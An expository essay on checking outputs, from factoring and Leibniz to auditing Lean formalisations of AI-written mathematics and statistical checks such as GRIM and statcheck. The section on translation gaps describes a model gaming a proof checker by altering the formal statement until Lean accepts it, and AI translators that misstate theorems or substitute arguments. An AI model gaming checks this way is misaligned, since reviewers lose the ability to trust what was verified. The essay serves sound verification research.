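# How checkable procedures detect errors in the work of people and language models

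## What it means to check an output without seeing how it was reached

Checking an output means deciding whether it is right. One way is to go back over the work that produced it. Another is to leave that work alone and examine the output, together with any supporting material, by a procedure that anyone can follow. The simplest cases are in arithmetic. Finding two smaller whole numbers whose product is 8,051 takes some labour, since a person who tries the primes in order (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on) fails twenty-two times before reaching 83. Confirming the answer takes one multiplication, 83 × 97 = 8,051, whether the pair came from a mathematician, a language model or a lucky guess.

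A grader can check a factorization without knowing how it was found. Carl Pomerance, who later devised a leading method for factoring large numbers, had five minutes to factor 8,051 in a high-school contest around 1960. *A Tale of Two Sieves* (Pomerance 1996) recounts that he spent a couple of them looking for a clever route, started dividing too late and missed the problem. He could have noticed that 8,051 is 8,100 − 49, or 90² − 7², which splits into (90 − 7) × (90 + 7). The grader only has to multiply 83 by 97 to check that answer. Pomerance observes that if a factoring method ends by producing a divisor, one can test the divisor without any theorem that the method works in general. One method from the 1920s splits 2,041 into 13 × 157 for some choices of intermediate numbers. For others it yields only the divisor 1, which is immediately recognizable as useless, so the failure does no harm.

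With larger numbers, finding the factors takes vastly more work than checking them. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) gives the example of the product of two 1,000-digit primes. Recovering the primes is practically impossible, but testing a proposed pair takes a split second.

The *producer* is the person or language model whose output is in question. The *claim* is what a reader takes the output to say, in the reader's own words. The *checker* is the procedure, program or person that accepts or rejects. Its input is the *checked object*, and its result is the *verdict*. In the contest, the student is the producer, the pair (83, 97) is the checked object, and the grader's multiplication is the checker. The claim may differ from the pair. Suppose the student had claimed that 83 and 97 are the *prime* factors of 8,051. The multiplication would confirm only part of that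 claim, because it would give the same result even if 83 were not prime. To check the rest, the grader would also have to divide each factor by 2, 3, 5 and 7.

### Wrong verdicts

An output is right if it meets its *specification*, a precise statement of the requirements. A checker can pass a wrong output, which is a *false acceptance*, or fail a right one, which is a *false rejection*. A *sound* checker never accepts a wrong output. A *complete* checker accepts every right output, provided the producer supplies any supporting material the checker requires. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025), a paper on programs with machine-checked guarantees, expresses both properties in terms of sets. If A is the set of programs the checker accepts and C is the set of acceptable programs, soundness means that A lies inside C, and completeness means that C lies inside A.

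Its example is a program meant to decide whether a whole number is prime, with a single test that checks whether the program returns "true" for the input 3. Every correct program does, so the test is complete. But a program that returns "true" for every number also passes, so the test is not sound. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a checker that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. If a sound checker accepts an output, the output is right, but if it rejects one, it may only have failed to handle a right output. If a complete but unsound checker rejects an output, the output is wrong, but it may accept wrong outputs too.

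Checkers that use random questions have some probability of error. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework* (2026) tabulates error bounds for six families of tasks. In all six, the chance of false acceptance is below 2⁻²³, about one in eight million, even if the producer chooses its answers to deceive the checker. In five of the six, an honest producer that follows the rules always passes.

No such bound is available when the checker is a language model. *Trust but Verify* (2026) notes that a model working near the limit of its competence may reject correct answers and miss flawed arguments. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard questions from many disciplines, the answers the checking model accepted were correct only slightly more often than those it rejected.

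### Errors of reasoning as errors of calculation

The multiplication is useful to others because its steps are explicit, anyone can repeat them, and the result does not depend on who does. An expert's feeling that a proof looks right may be very reliable, but it has none of these properties.

The philosopher and mathematician Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz hoped to make reasoning in general as checkable as mathematics. In *The True Method*, probably written in 1677, he explained why mathematics was his model. He could expose a false theorem without examining or even knowing its proof, because a calculation with ink and paper would reveal the error. In *The Art of Discovery*, written in 1685, he wanted people to set out arguments as concretely as a mathematician's working, so that "we can find our error at a glance" (quoted in English in Things Have History's *Leibniz's calculus ratiocinator, or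 let us calculate who is right*).

One of Leibniz's examples is the statement that 1,677 × 365 = 612,105. One checks it by working on the symbols rather than by making 365 piles of 1,677 stones. One way is casting out nines, which means adding up the digits of each number until a single digit remains. Here 1,677 gives 3 and 365 gives 5; 3 × 5 is 15, which gives 6; and 612,105 also gives 6. A mismatch would have proved an error, but a match doesn't prove the answer is right, since the wrong answer 612,015 has the same digits and also passes. Leibniz wrote that calculation exposes an error "however small it may be", which overstates what this test can do. The test is complete, because every correct answer passes, but not sound, because some wrong answers pass too.

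Leibniz proposed to invent symbols that would express all thoughts as precisely as numerals express numbers. *The Logic of Leibniz* (Couturat, 1901, translated 2012) collects the passages in which he expected every fallacy in such a notation to become an error of calculation, as easy to see as a mistake in grammar. He added that calculation could settle only what follows by reasoning from the information given, which would have to come from experience.

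Leibniz never completed the language. The closest things to it today are *proof assistants*, programs such as Lean and Rocq in which people or language models write statements and proofs in a formal language, and a small core program, the *kernel*, checks whether each step follows the rules. Ochigame (2023), in *Automated Mathematics and the Reconfiguration of Proof and Labor*, uses the philosopher Ian Hacking's term "Leibnizian" for the ideal of a proof that can be checked mechanically, line by line. The rival "Cartesian" ideal is a proof that a person can hold in mind all at once. Most mathematics meets neither ideal. Mathematicians accept a published proof if they believe that every step would survive checking, and they base that belief largely on the understanding of specialists they trust.

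### Why a language model's computation is not an argument

A language model only calculates, so it might seem to be an example of what Leibniz wanted. It takes a text, computes a probability for each word or fragment of a word that could come next, picks one, appends it and starts again. It computes these probabilities through many additions, multiplications and other simple operations on billions of stored numbers, which were adjusted by training on very large amounts of text. Anyone with those numbers and enough hardware can repeat every step.

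Repeating a language model's computation establishes only that the model produces a given text. As Couturat explains, Leibniz required each symbol to correspond to a concept and each combination of symbols to mirror the combination of concepts, so a bad inference would break a rule of the calculation. Nobody assigned such meanings to the numbers in a language model, and none of its billions of operations takes a premise to a conclusion by itself. A model can therefore compute a false answer without making an arithmetical mistake. Researchers have had some success in working out what groups of these numbers represent, but this falls far short of a line-by-line justification of an answer. Many models also write out reasoning before they answer. A reader can check that reasoning as an argument but cannot assume that it records how the model reached the answer, because it is itself output.

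How well an answer reads is also poor evidence that it is correct. Cook writes in *Automation and Validation* (2025) that a model's results are plausible by construction but not always correct.

### Grounds for trusting an output

A reader who cannot see how an output was reached can still trust it on three grounds. One is a check of the output itself, as with 83 × 97.

In another kind of check, the reader examines an argument that the producer supplies with the output. For example, a producer who claims that 8,053 is prime can attach the remainders from dividing it by each of the twenty-four primes up to 89, none of which is zero. These remainders show that 8,053 is prime because, if it were a product of smaller numbers, it would have a prime factor no larger than its square root, which is a little under 90. The reader has to check the divisions and this reasoning, but not how the producer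 came to suspect that the number was prime.

The remaining reason to accept an output is the producer's record, meaning that similar outputs from the same source have usually turned out right. People trust most of what they read for this reason, but it is weaker than it looks as evidence about a particular output, because the record does not show which outputs are wrong. Cook remarks that an AI whose work is correct 90% of the time could be very valuable, provided one can identify the other 10%.

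*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of guarantee. One limits how often wrong answers are accepted, whatever strategy the producer uses. The other gives an average error over a range of tasks, which stops being informative when new tasks differ from the old ones or someone selects tasks on which the producer fails. One system can combine both kinds, as in the "self-proving" models of Amit and colleagues, which the paper also describes. In these, a fixed checker questions the model about each answer. The checker has to be sound against every producer, while the model's success in convincing it is only an average. If that average is poor, fewer answers are accepted, but the accepted ones are no less trustworthy. For a similar reason, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) leaves correctness out of its definition of a checkable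 producer, because a model may answer some problems wrongly and give correct, checkable proofs for others.

Someone who checks an output still relies on the checker's track record. A person who accepts a proof because Rocq accepted it is trusting that Rocq works well, and philosophers dispute whether such reliance amounts to knowledge. Cook considers the practical risk very small, because specialists have put hundreds of person-years into the software and a faulty proof would pass only if its error happened to exploit an unknown bug. Cook thinks a person is far more likely to have proved a different statement from the one they intended.

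### The two gaps

The more likely failure lies outside the checker. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) describes any check as a sequence of claim, checked object (which it calls the "artefact") and verdict. A reliable tool closes the gap between the checked object and the verdict, but not the gap between the claim and the checked object. If a proof assistant accepts a proof, the formal statement does follow from the axioms, but the verdict doesn't show whether that statement is the one the author made.

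A small run from October 2026 illustrates the gaps. Eigner and colleagues had a language model use three tools to check the claim that the largest value of *xe*⁻ˣ, for *x* from 0 upwards, is 0.37. The true maximum is 1/*e*, or 0.36788 to five places, so the claim is false if 0.37 means exactly 37/100 and true if it is a rounded figure. Lean verified a disproof of the exact reading and a proof of the rounded one, and the Wolfram Language gave the same results. MATLAB found the right value at the right point but could not show that it was the maximum, so it left both readings undecided. This is an example of the second gap, a lack of completeness. None of the tools could determine which reading was intended, which is an example of the first gap.

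In larger cases the difference is harder to see. Eigner and colleagues cite a Lean version of a claimed result about fluid flow in which one estimate had *m* + 5 derivatives where the text had *m* + 4. In statistics, a script may run a different test from the one the paper states, or leave out different data. Cook found this problem in collision-avoidance software for drones. Its formal guarantee held if two objects flew at precisely the same altitude and constant velocity, but aircraft flying that way would hardly need the software.

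Language models make the first gap more pressing, because the model that produces a result often also translates it for the checker. When finding and checking are separate jobs, a mistake by the finder may cause a check to fail but cannot get a false statement past a sound checker. This protection covers only the statement the checker receives. If success means that Lean accepts the file, a model can keep revising the file until it passes. Eigner and colleagues, following earlier work by Bastounis and others, point out that this rewards changing the statement as readily as improving the proof. So even with a sound checker, the model can still introduce errors in the translation.

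Adding more tools does not help much, because two tools that receive the same misreading will give matching results. An audit can compare what each tool checked with the original wording, but someone who knows what the author meant by a figure such as 0.37 still has to decide which reading is right.

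## Stating the claim so that a check can fail it

Anyone who wants a check to catch wrong answers must first say what a right answer is, and it is easy to leave something out even for simple tasks. If a program is asked to sort the list 3, 1, 2 and the specification requires only that the output be in order, a program that returns 1, 1, 1 passes, since no number is smaller than the one before. Requiring the output to have the same items as the input is still not enough, because 1, 2, 3, 3 is in order, adds no new number and omits none. A full specification requires that each item be at least as large as the one before it and that every value occur exactly as many times in the output as in the input.

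A specification can also be too strict. If it required each item to be larger than the one before, a program that correctly sorted 3, 1, 1 into 1, 1, 3 would fail. The checker may be working perfectly in spite of either kind of fault. If the specification requires only that the output be in order, the checker is correct to accept 1, 1, 1, even though that is the wrong output for 3, 1, 1. Trying a specification on a few outputs that are obviously right or wrong will often expose both kinds of fault.

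### Fermat's Last Theorem in two lines

In mathematics, the specification of a proof is the statement it has to prove. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who leads a project to formalise a proof of the theorem, gives a two-line Lean version in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on his blog Xena. It states that for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, if *n* ≥ 3 then *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ ≠ *c*ⁿ. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false because 0 is a natural number in Lean and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

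Someone would probably notice this slip, because every attempt to prove the false statement would fail. A slip that leaves the statement true is more dangerous. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, imagine a translator that receives the sentence "there are infinitely many odd numbers" and writes "prime" instead of "odd". Both sentences are true and provable, so Lean would accept a proof of the wrong one without any sign of the error.

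A true statement can have no content, in which case logicians call it vacuous. "Every even prime greater than 2 is a square" and "every even prime greater than 2 is not a square" are both true because no such prime exists. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, an audit of five widely used sets of Lean problems for testing language models, reports 4,833 findings. Software certified 398 of them, including vacuous theorems and statements with counterexamples. When a model proves a vacuous theorem, the proof is valid but shows nothing about the intended problem.

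A *faithful formalisation* has the same meaning as the text it translates. Eigner and colleagues list what has to match: the objects, the order of phrases such as "for every" and "there is", the hypotheses, the conclusion with every number in it, and the presuppositions (everything the claim names must exist). Buzzard's two-line version gets the objects wrong because it covers 0, which the theorem does not.

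### OpenAI's October 2026 release

Buzzard recommends four questions to ask about Lean code, especially code that a language model wrote. The first is whether the Lean statement matches the informal one. He applies this question to the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026. *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) reports that the papers claim full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models averaged three hours per result.

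About 45% of the papers came with Lean code. Of some 290 formalised results, Buzzard counts around 38 (13%) whose code does not even state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI supplied this code without claiming that it did. Paper 194, for example, claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, which Buzzard considers an impressive achievement in itself. A mathematician posting as theHigherGeometer (2026) believes that the code for another paper, on the homotopy hypothesis, has the same defect.

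Other counts of the release differ. Eigner and colleagues give 719 manuscripts in 372 families, with formalisations for about 42% of the main results. OpenAI has retracted three papers because of a sign error, which may explain why one total is 719 and the other 722. None of the three had Lean code. The figures for Lean code are harder to reconcile, since 45% of 722 is about 325, well above 290. People may have counted different things, such as papers in one case and theorems in the other.

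DeMillo and Lipton argued in 1979 that a theorem becomes credible through the scrutiny of other mathematicians. They call automated proof a dead end, and specification is one of their three objections to it. The 38 cases support this objection insofar as they show that somebody has to read the statements. They are weaker evidence that automated proof is a dead end, because a reader can find such mismatches without reading any of the proofs.

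*What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) proposes to measure a formalisation against the paper it formalises, one definition, lemma or theorem at a time. Another reason it gives for doing so is that Lean files can compile even when their central theorem depends, perhaps several steps back, on "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.

### The definitions under a statement

Someone who knows Lean can usually compare two statements easily, but it becomes hard when a statement uses concepts that are not yet in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Human experts check Mathlib carefully, so a reader can normally trust its definitions without checking them further. New definitions have not had that review. Each may depend on others, and a mistake in any of them changes what the theorem means even though its wording stays the same.

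Checking a formal statement can require a lot of reading. Stating the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, in Lean recently took more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. The crucial definitions in the formalised classification of finite simple groups take up about 5,600 lines, and Buzzard has yet to meet anyone who claims to have checked all of the most important ones. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) includes instructions for an AI audit of such statements, which tell the model to look for subtle errors in the underlying definitions too.

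In physics, a definition can be mathematically sound and still describe the wrong thing. *The Future of AI-assisted Physics* (Krippendorf, Sarra and Tooby-Smith, 2026) defines a particle in Lean as a positive mass *m* and a velocity *v*, and proves that its kinetic energy, ½*mv*², is never negative. The proof is correct, but the definition leaves out charge, spin and relativity, so a physicist has to judge whether it suits a given system.

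One way to test a new definition is to prove familiar facts about it. Suppose a definition of "prime" accidentally includes the number 1. Then 6 is both 2 × 3 and 1 × 2 × 3, so the well-known fact that every whole number above 1 has only one factorization into primes becomes false, and any attempt to prove it fails. *Beyond the Library* (Soltani Moakhar, Gholami and colleagues, 2026) describes a translation system called Theo that picks well-known properties of each new concept, formalizes them and tries to prove them. A failed proof can also mean that the definition is right but awkward to work with. Even if every proof succeeds, the definition may still be wrong in a way that the chosen properties don't test.

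### A correct theorem beside an unchecked argument

Even if the formal statement is faithful, the proof that Lean accepts may differ from the one in the text. Bastounis and colleagues show this with the cubic *p*(*x*) = *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1, which is never negative for *x* ≥ −1. They wrote a wrong proof of this fact, which factors the cubic as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² and asserts that both factors are non-negative. The correct factorization is (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and *x* − 1 is negative when *x* is below 1. They asked ChatGPT, running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model, to write this argument as a Lean proof. It returned a correct proof that used the correct factorization, and Lean accepted it.

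The result was correct about whether the cubic is ever negative in that range, but it would have misled someone, such as a student, who wanted to know whether the written proof was right. Lean does not test whether a translation is what Eigner and colleagues call *argument-faithful*, meaning that it follows the author's reasoning as well as the author's statement.

Bastounis and colleagues' main case is OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of viscous fluids. The proof establishes that a solution can blow up, meaning a smooth flow can stop being smooth after a finite time. OpenAI published a paper and a Lean formalisation together, and the two differ in places.

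One difference between the paper and the Lean version is in an auxiliary estimate for a solution φ of the equation *N*φ = *F*. Here *N* takes the derivative of φ in a fixed direction, and *F* is a smooth function that repeats in two directions. The estimate bounds the derivatives of φ up to order *m* by derivatives of *F* up to order *m* + 4 in the paper and *m* + 5 in the Lean version.

The Lean proof needs an extra derivative because it adds up waves differently. Both versions break *F* into simple waves, each with a frequency *k* made of two whole numbers. The more derivatives of *F* are bounded, the faster its waves must shrink as the frequency grows. With *m* + 4 derivatives, they shrink at least as fast as (1 + |*k*|) to the power −(*m* + 4). Taking *m* derivatives of φ uses up *m* of those powers and undoing *N* uses up one more, which leaves (1 + |*k*|)⁻³. The number of frequencies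 of size about *r* grows in proportion to *r*, so the total behaves like the sum of *r* × *r*⁻³ = 1/*r*² over all *r*, and that sum is finite. The Lean proof uses a general lemma that works with a fourth power instead of a third, so it needs one more derivative. Its estimate is therefore weaker, since it assumes more about *F* without proving more about φ.

The paper and the Lean version also differ in the proof that two solutions of the same problem must coincide. The paper bounds a pressure term by a measure of the size of the difference between the two velocities. The Lean bound also includes a measure of how sharply that difference varies in space, and the paper's other inequalities cannot remove this extra term. The Lean bound is stronger in one respect, because it holds at every moment and the paper's holds at almost every moment. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that the two bounds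 are hard to compare.

None of this undermines the formal theorem. Lean checked that the weaker estimate was enough for the step that used it, and it checked every later step up to the final statement. If that statement is right, the theorem stands, and *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) lists the Navier–Stokes blow-up, with an external force acting on the fluid, among formalised theorems. Bastounis and colleagues agree that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and they do not claim that the paper's own proof is wrong. They argue that the Lean code gives no assurance about that proof. This matters to anyone who wants to learn from the paper or borrow from it. For example, a mathematician who used the four-derivative estimate elsewhere would be relying on an argument that no machine has checked.

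### A limit on all translators

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no translator can be faithful in every case. In their example, a textbook author picks a polynomial *p* with whole-number coefficients and defines *n* as the smallest natural number for which *p*(*n*, *x*₁, …, *x*ₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers *x*₁, …, *x*ₖ. The author then sets *r* = 1/(*n* + 1) and remarks that (*r* + 1)² = *r*² + 2*r* + 1. This remark presupposes that *r* exists, which is true only if the equation has no solution for at least one *n*. The remark is therefore harder to translate than it looks, even though the identity holds for every number.

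Take *p* to be *x*₁ + *x*₂ − *n*. For every *n*, the equation has the solution *x*₁ = *n*, *x*₂ = 0, so there is no smallest *n* without a solution, and *r* does not exist. A faithful translator would have to decline to translate the remark, but a natural Lean version of it compiles. The usual Lean expression for "the smallest number such that" returns 0 when no such number exists. This makes *n* equal to 0 and *r* equal to 1, and Lean then accepts the identity for a number that the author never defined.

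If *p* has nine or more unknowns besides *n*, no algorithm can tell in every case whether the number *n* exists. Even an algorithm that could solve the *halting problem*, the question of whether a given program ever stops, which no program can answer in every case, would not be enough. The number exists if *there is* an *n* for which *every* choice of the unknowns fails to solve the equation. Checking whether every choice fails for a single *n* is already as hard as the halting problem, and the algorithm must also search for *n*. Definitions with more alternations of "there is" and "for every" are harder still, without limit. Bastounis and colleagues sum this up informally by saying that faithful translation is harder than any computational problem.

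The theorem is correct, but it applies to a translator that must always give either a faithful translation or a correct refusal. It doesn't rule out one that sometimes answers "undecided", as Eigner and colleagues recommend. A translator could also put the presupposition into the formal statement as a hypothesis ("if such an *n* exists"), where any reader would see it. A worst-case result also doesn't prevent anyone from settling a particular sentence, and settling the one for *x*₁ + *x*₂ − *n* took one line.

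Eigner and colleagues treat the theorem as a reason to keep a person involved in checking. This is a weak reason, because people have no general method for the hard polynomials either. A better reason is that resolving much everyday ambiguity, as with the figure 0.37, depends on knowing what the author meant, not on computation.

### How often translations go wrong

Practical experience is more worrying than the theorem. In spring 2026, researchers at Meta announced that they had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. They had checked the translations for faithfulness, mostly with other AI systems. Bastounis and colleagues quote members of the Lean community who then examined the files. The researchers claimed to have formalised 56% of the target statements in one book, but Jack McCarthy could not find a single formalised statement there without a fatal error.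 Brian Nugent reported that in algebraic geometry the project had apparently proved only what Mathlib already contained.

Human translators make such mistakes too. miniF2F is a set of competition problems, each written in ordinary language and in Lean, that researchers have long used to test AI provers. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* reports discrepancies between the two versions of more than half the problems. With both versions corrected, the best accuracy for translating a problem and then proving it rose from 40% to 70%, so much of the models' apparent weakness came from faulty specifications.

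Martin Vechev's group at ETH Zurich audited more recent work and found inconsistencies across publications from OpenAI, the company Axiom Math and 29 other AI-assisted proofs, according to *Millennium Prize Problems Status Update* (Cole, 2026). In several cases the paper described one method and the code used another, as with Navier–Stokes. Cole does not report how many mismatches affected the theorem itself, which would be more serious. Leonardo de Moura, who co-founded the organization that develops Lean, calls mistakes in stating a problem serious but is less concerned about a changed argument if the solution still holds.

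Vechev's group built a system called HumanLean to prevent such mismatches. It produces formalisations that are easier for people to read and that include the assumptions and the results cited from elsewhere. The group used it on nine papers, and human reviewers found no mismatches. That is encouraging, but nine papers are too few to show much. A system that misstated the main theorem 13% of the time, the rate Buzzard found in OpenAI's release, would still have more than a one in four chance of stating all nine main theorems correctly. De Moura also questions whether another AI tool is the right remedy.

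### Auditing a translation

A reader can do a good deal of checking without any special system. Eigner and colleagues describe a *fidelity audit*, a nine-step procedure for finding out whether a check addressed the claim the author made. Its main ideas are simple and apply equally to a Lean proof, a statistical script or a simulation.

The audit starts with the reader writing down the claim in the author's words, along with its objects, hypotheses, conclusion and presuppositions, before running any tool. If the wording is ambiguous, the reader lists every interpretation. If the author's argument matters as well as the conclusion, the reader records that too. From then on, nobody may substitute an easier statement, add a hypothesis or repair the argument without the consent of the person responsible for the claim. Software can enforce part of this. After a model finishes a proof, Theo puts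 the original formal statement back into the file and compiles it again, so a proof of an altered statement will fail.

The next step is to translate the checked object back into words, as literally as possible. For Buzzard's two-line version of Fermat's theorem, a good back-translation begins "for all whole numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* from 0 upwards", which makes the mistake obvious. A loose one, such as "no *n*th power is the sum of two others", would hide it. Someone who already knows what the statement should say is more likely to write the loose version. In Theo, a model therefore does the back-translation without seeing the original, after a tool has removed any comments that might reveal it. Models also compare the code with the original directly, and a single confirmed discrepancy is enough to reject the translation. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues used the system on seven research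 papers, and human experts who checked the results judged them faithful. The system also uncovered a gap in one paper's published proof.

Bastounis and colleagues rightly object that the back-translation may itself be unfaithful. A match therefore proves nothing by itself, but a mismatch is still useful because it gives the reader a particular phrase to check. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) describes a system that makes the comparison easier by setting each hypothesis of the Lean theorem beside the assumption it translates from the paper and marking any hypotheses the paper leaves unstated. An author can review the list without reading any Lean proofs.

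The reader can then change one thing and run the check again. In a correct formalisation of Fermat's theorem, replacing *n* ≥ 3 with *n* ≥ 2 makes the statement false, since 3² + 4² = 5². If the checker still accepted the proof, the formal statement could not mean what it appears to mean. The same test exposes the vacuous theorem about even primes, because the checker accepts it with either "is a square" or "is not a square" as the conclusion. In statistics, the reader might remove a group of patients that the paper says was decisive. If the result stays exactly the same, the script probably never used their data.

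A check that still passes doesn't always indicate a mistake, because the theorem may be true under weaker hypotheses than its author stated. The test also misses some errors. In the textbook example, the proof of (*r* + 1)² = *r*² + 2*r* + 1 works for any *r*, so changing the polynomial has no effect, as one would expect of an identity true of all numbers. To find the error, someone has to know that Lean substitutes 0 for a minimum that does not exist. Eigner and colleagues therefore include a separate search for such default values, as well as for "sorry" and unexpected axioms.

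The audit gives each claim one of five verdicts: faithful, proof changed, statement changed, undecided or not proven. If more than one applies, the most serious counts. "Statement changed" is the most serious because, without that verdict, a reader would take the result as an answer to the original question. By this standard, the four-derivative estimate in the Navier–Stokes paper has a changed statement. The blow-up theorem has only a changed proof, if its formal statement is faithful. Eigner and colleagues have tried their framework only on the small run that included the 0.37 claim, so it is not yet known how many mismatches the audit would catch in a large body of work.

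No test can settle some of the remaining differences, because they depend on what the author meant. Eigner and colleagues leave these to the person responsible for the claim. The auditor, which may be an AI model, lists the possible readings but may not pick the one that is easiest to verify. If one reading could be true and another false, both go forward as separate claims. This works well when the author can answer. But Proofs and Prompts points out that the papers in OpenAI's release name only the company, with no individual authors. A reader who wants to use one of these papers may have to choose which reading to rely on and check it.

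## Partial checks: consistency tests, program tests and samples

Once it is clear what an answer claims, a reader can often look for errors without redoing the work, by testing for a feature that every correct answer must have and that is easier to check than the answer itself. For example, the average of 28 whole numbers must be a multiple of 1/28. An answer without the feature is wrong, but the test misses some errors, and the reader needs to know which.

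### Casting out nines

Casting out nines, the digit-adding test from Leibniz's example, catches only some wrong answers. To check 347 × 286, we add the digits of each number until one digit remains, which gives 5 and 7. Their product, 35, reduces to 8, as does the right answer, 99,242. The test catches the wrong answer 99,252, which reduces to 9, but misses 99,422, which has two digits swapped and still reduces to 8.

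The test works because 10, 100, 1,000 and every higher power of ten are one more than a multiple of 9. So 400 leaves the same remainder as 4 when divided by 9, and any number leaves the same remainder as the sum of its digits. The test compares these remainders, so it misses an error exactly when the wrong answer differs from the right one by a multiple of 9. Here the difference is 180, or 20 × 9. The test would miss about one random error in nine, which is tolerable, but it misses every swap of digits, a common mistake when people copy numbers.

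A similar test with 11 catches this error. Alternately adding and subtracting the digits from the right gives 7 − 4 + 3 = 6 for 347 and 6 − 8 + 2 = 0 for 286, so the answer must give 6 × 0 = 0. The right answer does, but 99,422 gives 4. This test catches any single wrong digit in the answer and any swap of two different neighbouring digits. It misses swaps of digits two places apart, as in 29,942, which also passes the test with nines. Together the two tests miss only errors that are multiples of 99.

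### Double-entry accounts

Bookkeepers build a similar check into their records by entering every transaction twice, as a debit in one account and an equal credit in another. If a shop pays £540 in rent, the bookkeeper debits the rent account £540 and credits the cash account £540. At the end of the month, the bookkeeper lists every account's balance in a *trial balance*. Total debits must equal total credits, because each transaction added the same amount to both.

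The totals will differ if the bookkeeper forgot one half of an entry, added up an account wrongly or wrote different amounts on the two sides. If the rent went into one account as £540 and the other as £450, the totals differ by £90. Swapping two digits changes a number by a multiple of 9, which is why casting out nines misses a swap and why bookkeepers who find a difference divisible by 9 look for one.

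A trial balance cannot reveal a payment that nobody recorded, or one that somebody recorded twice. It also balances if the rent is entered as the same wrong amount on both sides, or goes into the account for repairs. Two mistakes can also offset each other, for example if one debit and one credit are both £90 too high. To find these errors, someone has to compare the accounts with outside evidence, such as a bank statement or a stock count.

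Cook gives the balance between a transaction's inputs and outputs as a simple example of a consistency check, and conservation of energy as a more sophisticated one. Both checks can pass when the result is wrong. For example, a simulation of a falling object can conserve energy and still be wrong because someone entered the wrong starting height.

### Published statistics

Readers of a scientific paper usually see summary figures and not the data, but some combinations of figures are impossible. Suppose a paper reports that 28 people answered a question on a scale from 1 to 7, with a mean of 5.19. The answers must add up to a whole number. A total of 145 gives a mean of 5.18 and a total of 146 gives 5.21, so no set of 28 answers has a mean of 5.19. Nick Brown and James Heathers proposed this check in 2016 and called it the GRIM test, short for "granularity-related inconsistency of means".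 A failed test shows that the report contains an error, but the error may be in the mean, the number of people or the description of the scale.

With 28 people, only 28 of the 100 possible two-digit endings can occur, so a mean with a random ending has a 28% chance of passing. With 75 people the chance is 75%, and with 100 or more every two-decimal mean is possible, so the test cannot detect errors. Checking several means makes detection more likely, since six made-up means for groups of 75 have only an 18% chance of all passing.

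Brown and Heathers examined 260 recent articles from three leading psychology journals and found 71 that they could test, of which 36 contained at least one mean that appeared impossible. They requested the data behind the 21 articles with the more serious problems and received data or enough information to check nine. All nine had at least one real reporting error. Some authors had excluded participants from the analysis but not from the reported sample size, and one had used a spreadsheet formula that selected the wrong cells. In one of the nine, however, some of the suspect means were correct. Brown and Heathers had overlooked that each was an average over several questions per person, which allows more possible values. Because they pursued only the worse cases, their results are weak evidence of how often a single odd mean is a false alarm.

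Another check is possible because some statistics determine others. A typical result in psychology looks like "*t*(28) = 2.0, *p* < .05". The *p*-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there is no real effect, and psychologists usually call a result significant if it is below 0.05. Anyone can calculate it from the test statistic, here 2.0, and the degrees of freedom, here 28, which depend on the sample size. A program called statcheck searches an article for results in this format, recalculates each *p*-value and compares it with the printed one. Statcheck allows for rounding, so it accepts the example even though a *t* of exactly 2.0 gives *p* = .055. The unrounded *t* could have been as high as 2.05, which gives *p* = .0498.

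Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015), in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, ran statcheck on 30,717 articles from eight journals. It could read results in 16,695 of them. Of these, 49.6% had at least one *p*-value that did not match its statistic, and 12.9% had a mismatch that changed whether the result was significant. The rates for individual *p*-values were lower, at 9.7% and 1.4%, but an article with readable results typically had 11 of them. A mismatch doesn't show which number is wrong. For example, if a misplaced decimal point turns a test statistic of 12.03 into 1.203, a correct *p*-value will look wrong.

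Some of statcheck's flags are false alarms. Researchers who run many tests can expect a few to look significant by luck, and careful ones raise their *p*-values to allow for this. A corrected *p*-value no longer matches its statistic, so statcheck may flag it even though the correction was appropriate. In *Sources of false positives and false negatives in the STATCHECK algorithm*, Schmidt (2016) called this an important flaw. Nuijten and colleagues had thought such corrections too rare to matter, because only 96 of their articles contained "Bonferroni", the name of the best-known correction. In *The validity of the tool "statcheck" in discovering statistical reporting inconsistencies* (2017), the program's developers acknowledged that corrections were more common than they had estimated, but found that these did not explain the high error rates.

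That study also reports that statcheck flagged between 85.3% and 100% of real inconsistencies and passed between 96% and 100% of consistent results, depending on the settings and assumptions. At the lower figures, if 10 out of 100 *p*-values were inconsistent, statcheck would flag eight or nine of those and three or four of the 90 consistent ones, so about three in ten flags would be false alarms.

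How much a false alarm matters depends on who sees it. When statcheck reports began to appear automatically on a public website for discussing research, some authors felt denounced, according to the psychology publisher PsychOpen, especially since some of the reported errors were false alarms. The German Psychological Society objected that nobody had consulted the authors before the reports were posted. An author who gets the same report before the paper is published can explain a false alarm or correct a real error. *Implementing Statcheck During Peer Review Is Related to a Steep Decline* compares two journals that used the program during review with two similar journals that did not, covering more than 7,000 articles. Inconsistencies fell considerably faster in the journals that used it. Crone and Green (2025) stress in *Tools of the data detective*, their review of such methods, that even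 a real anomaly is not by itself evidence of fraud.

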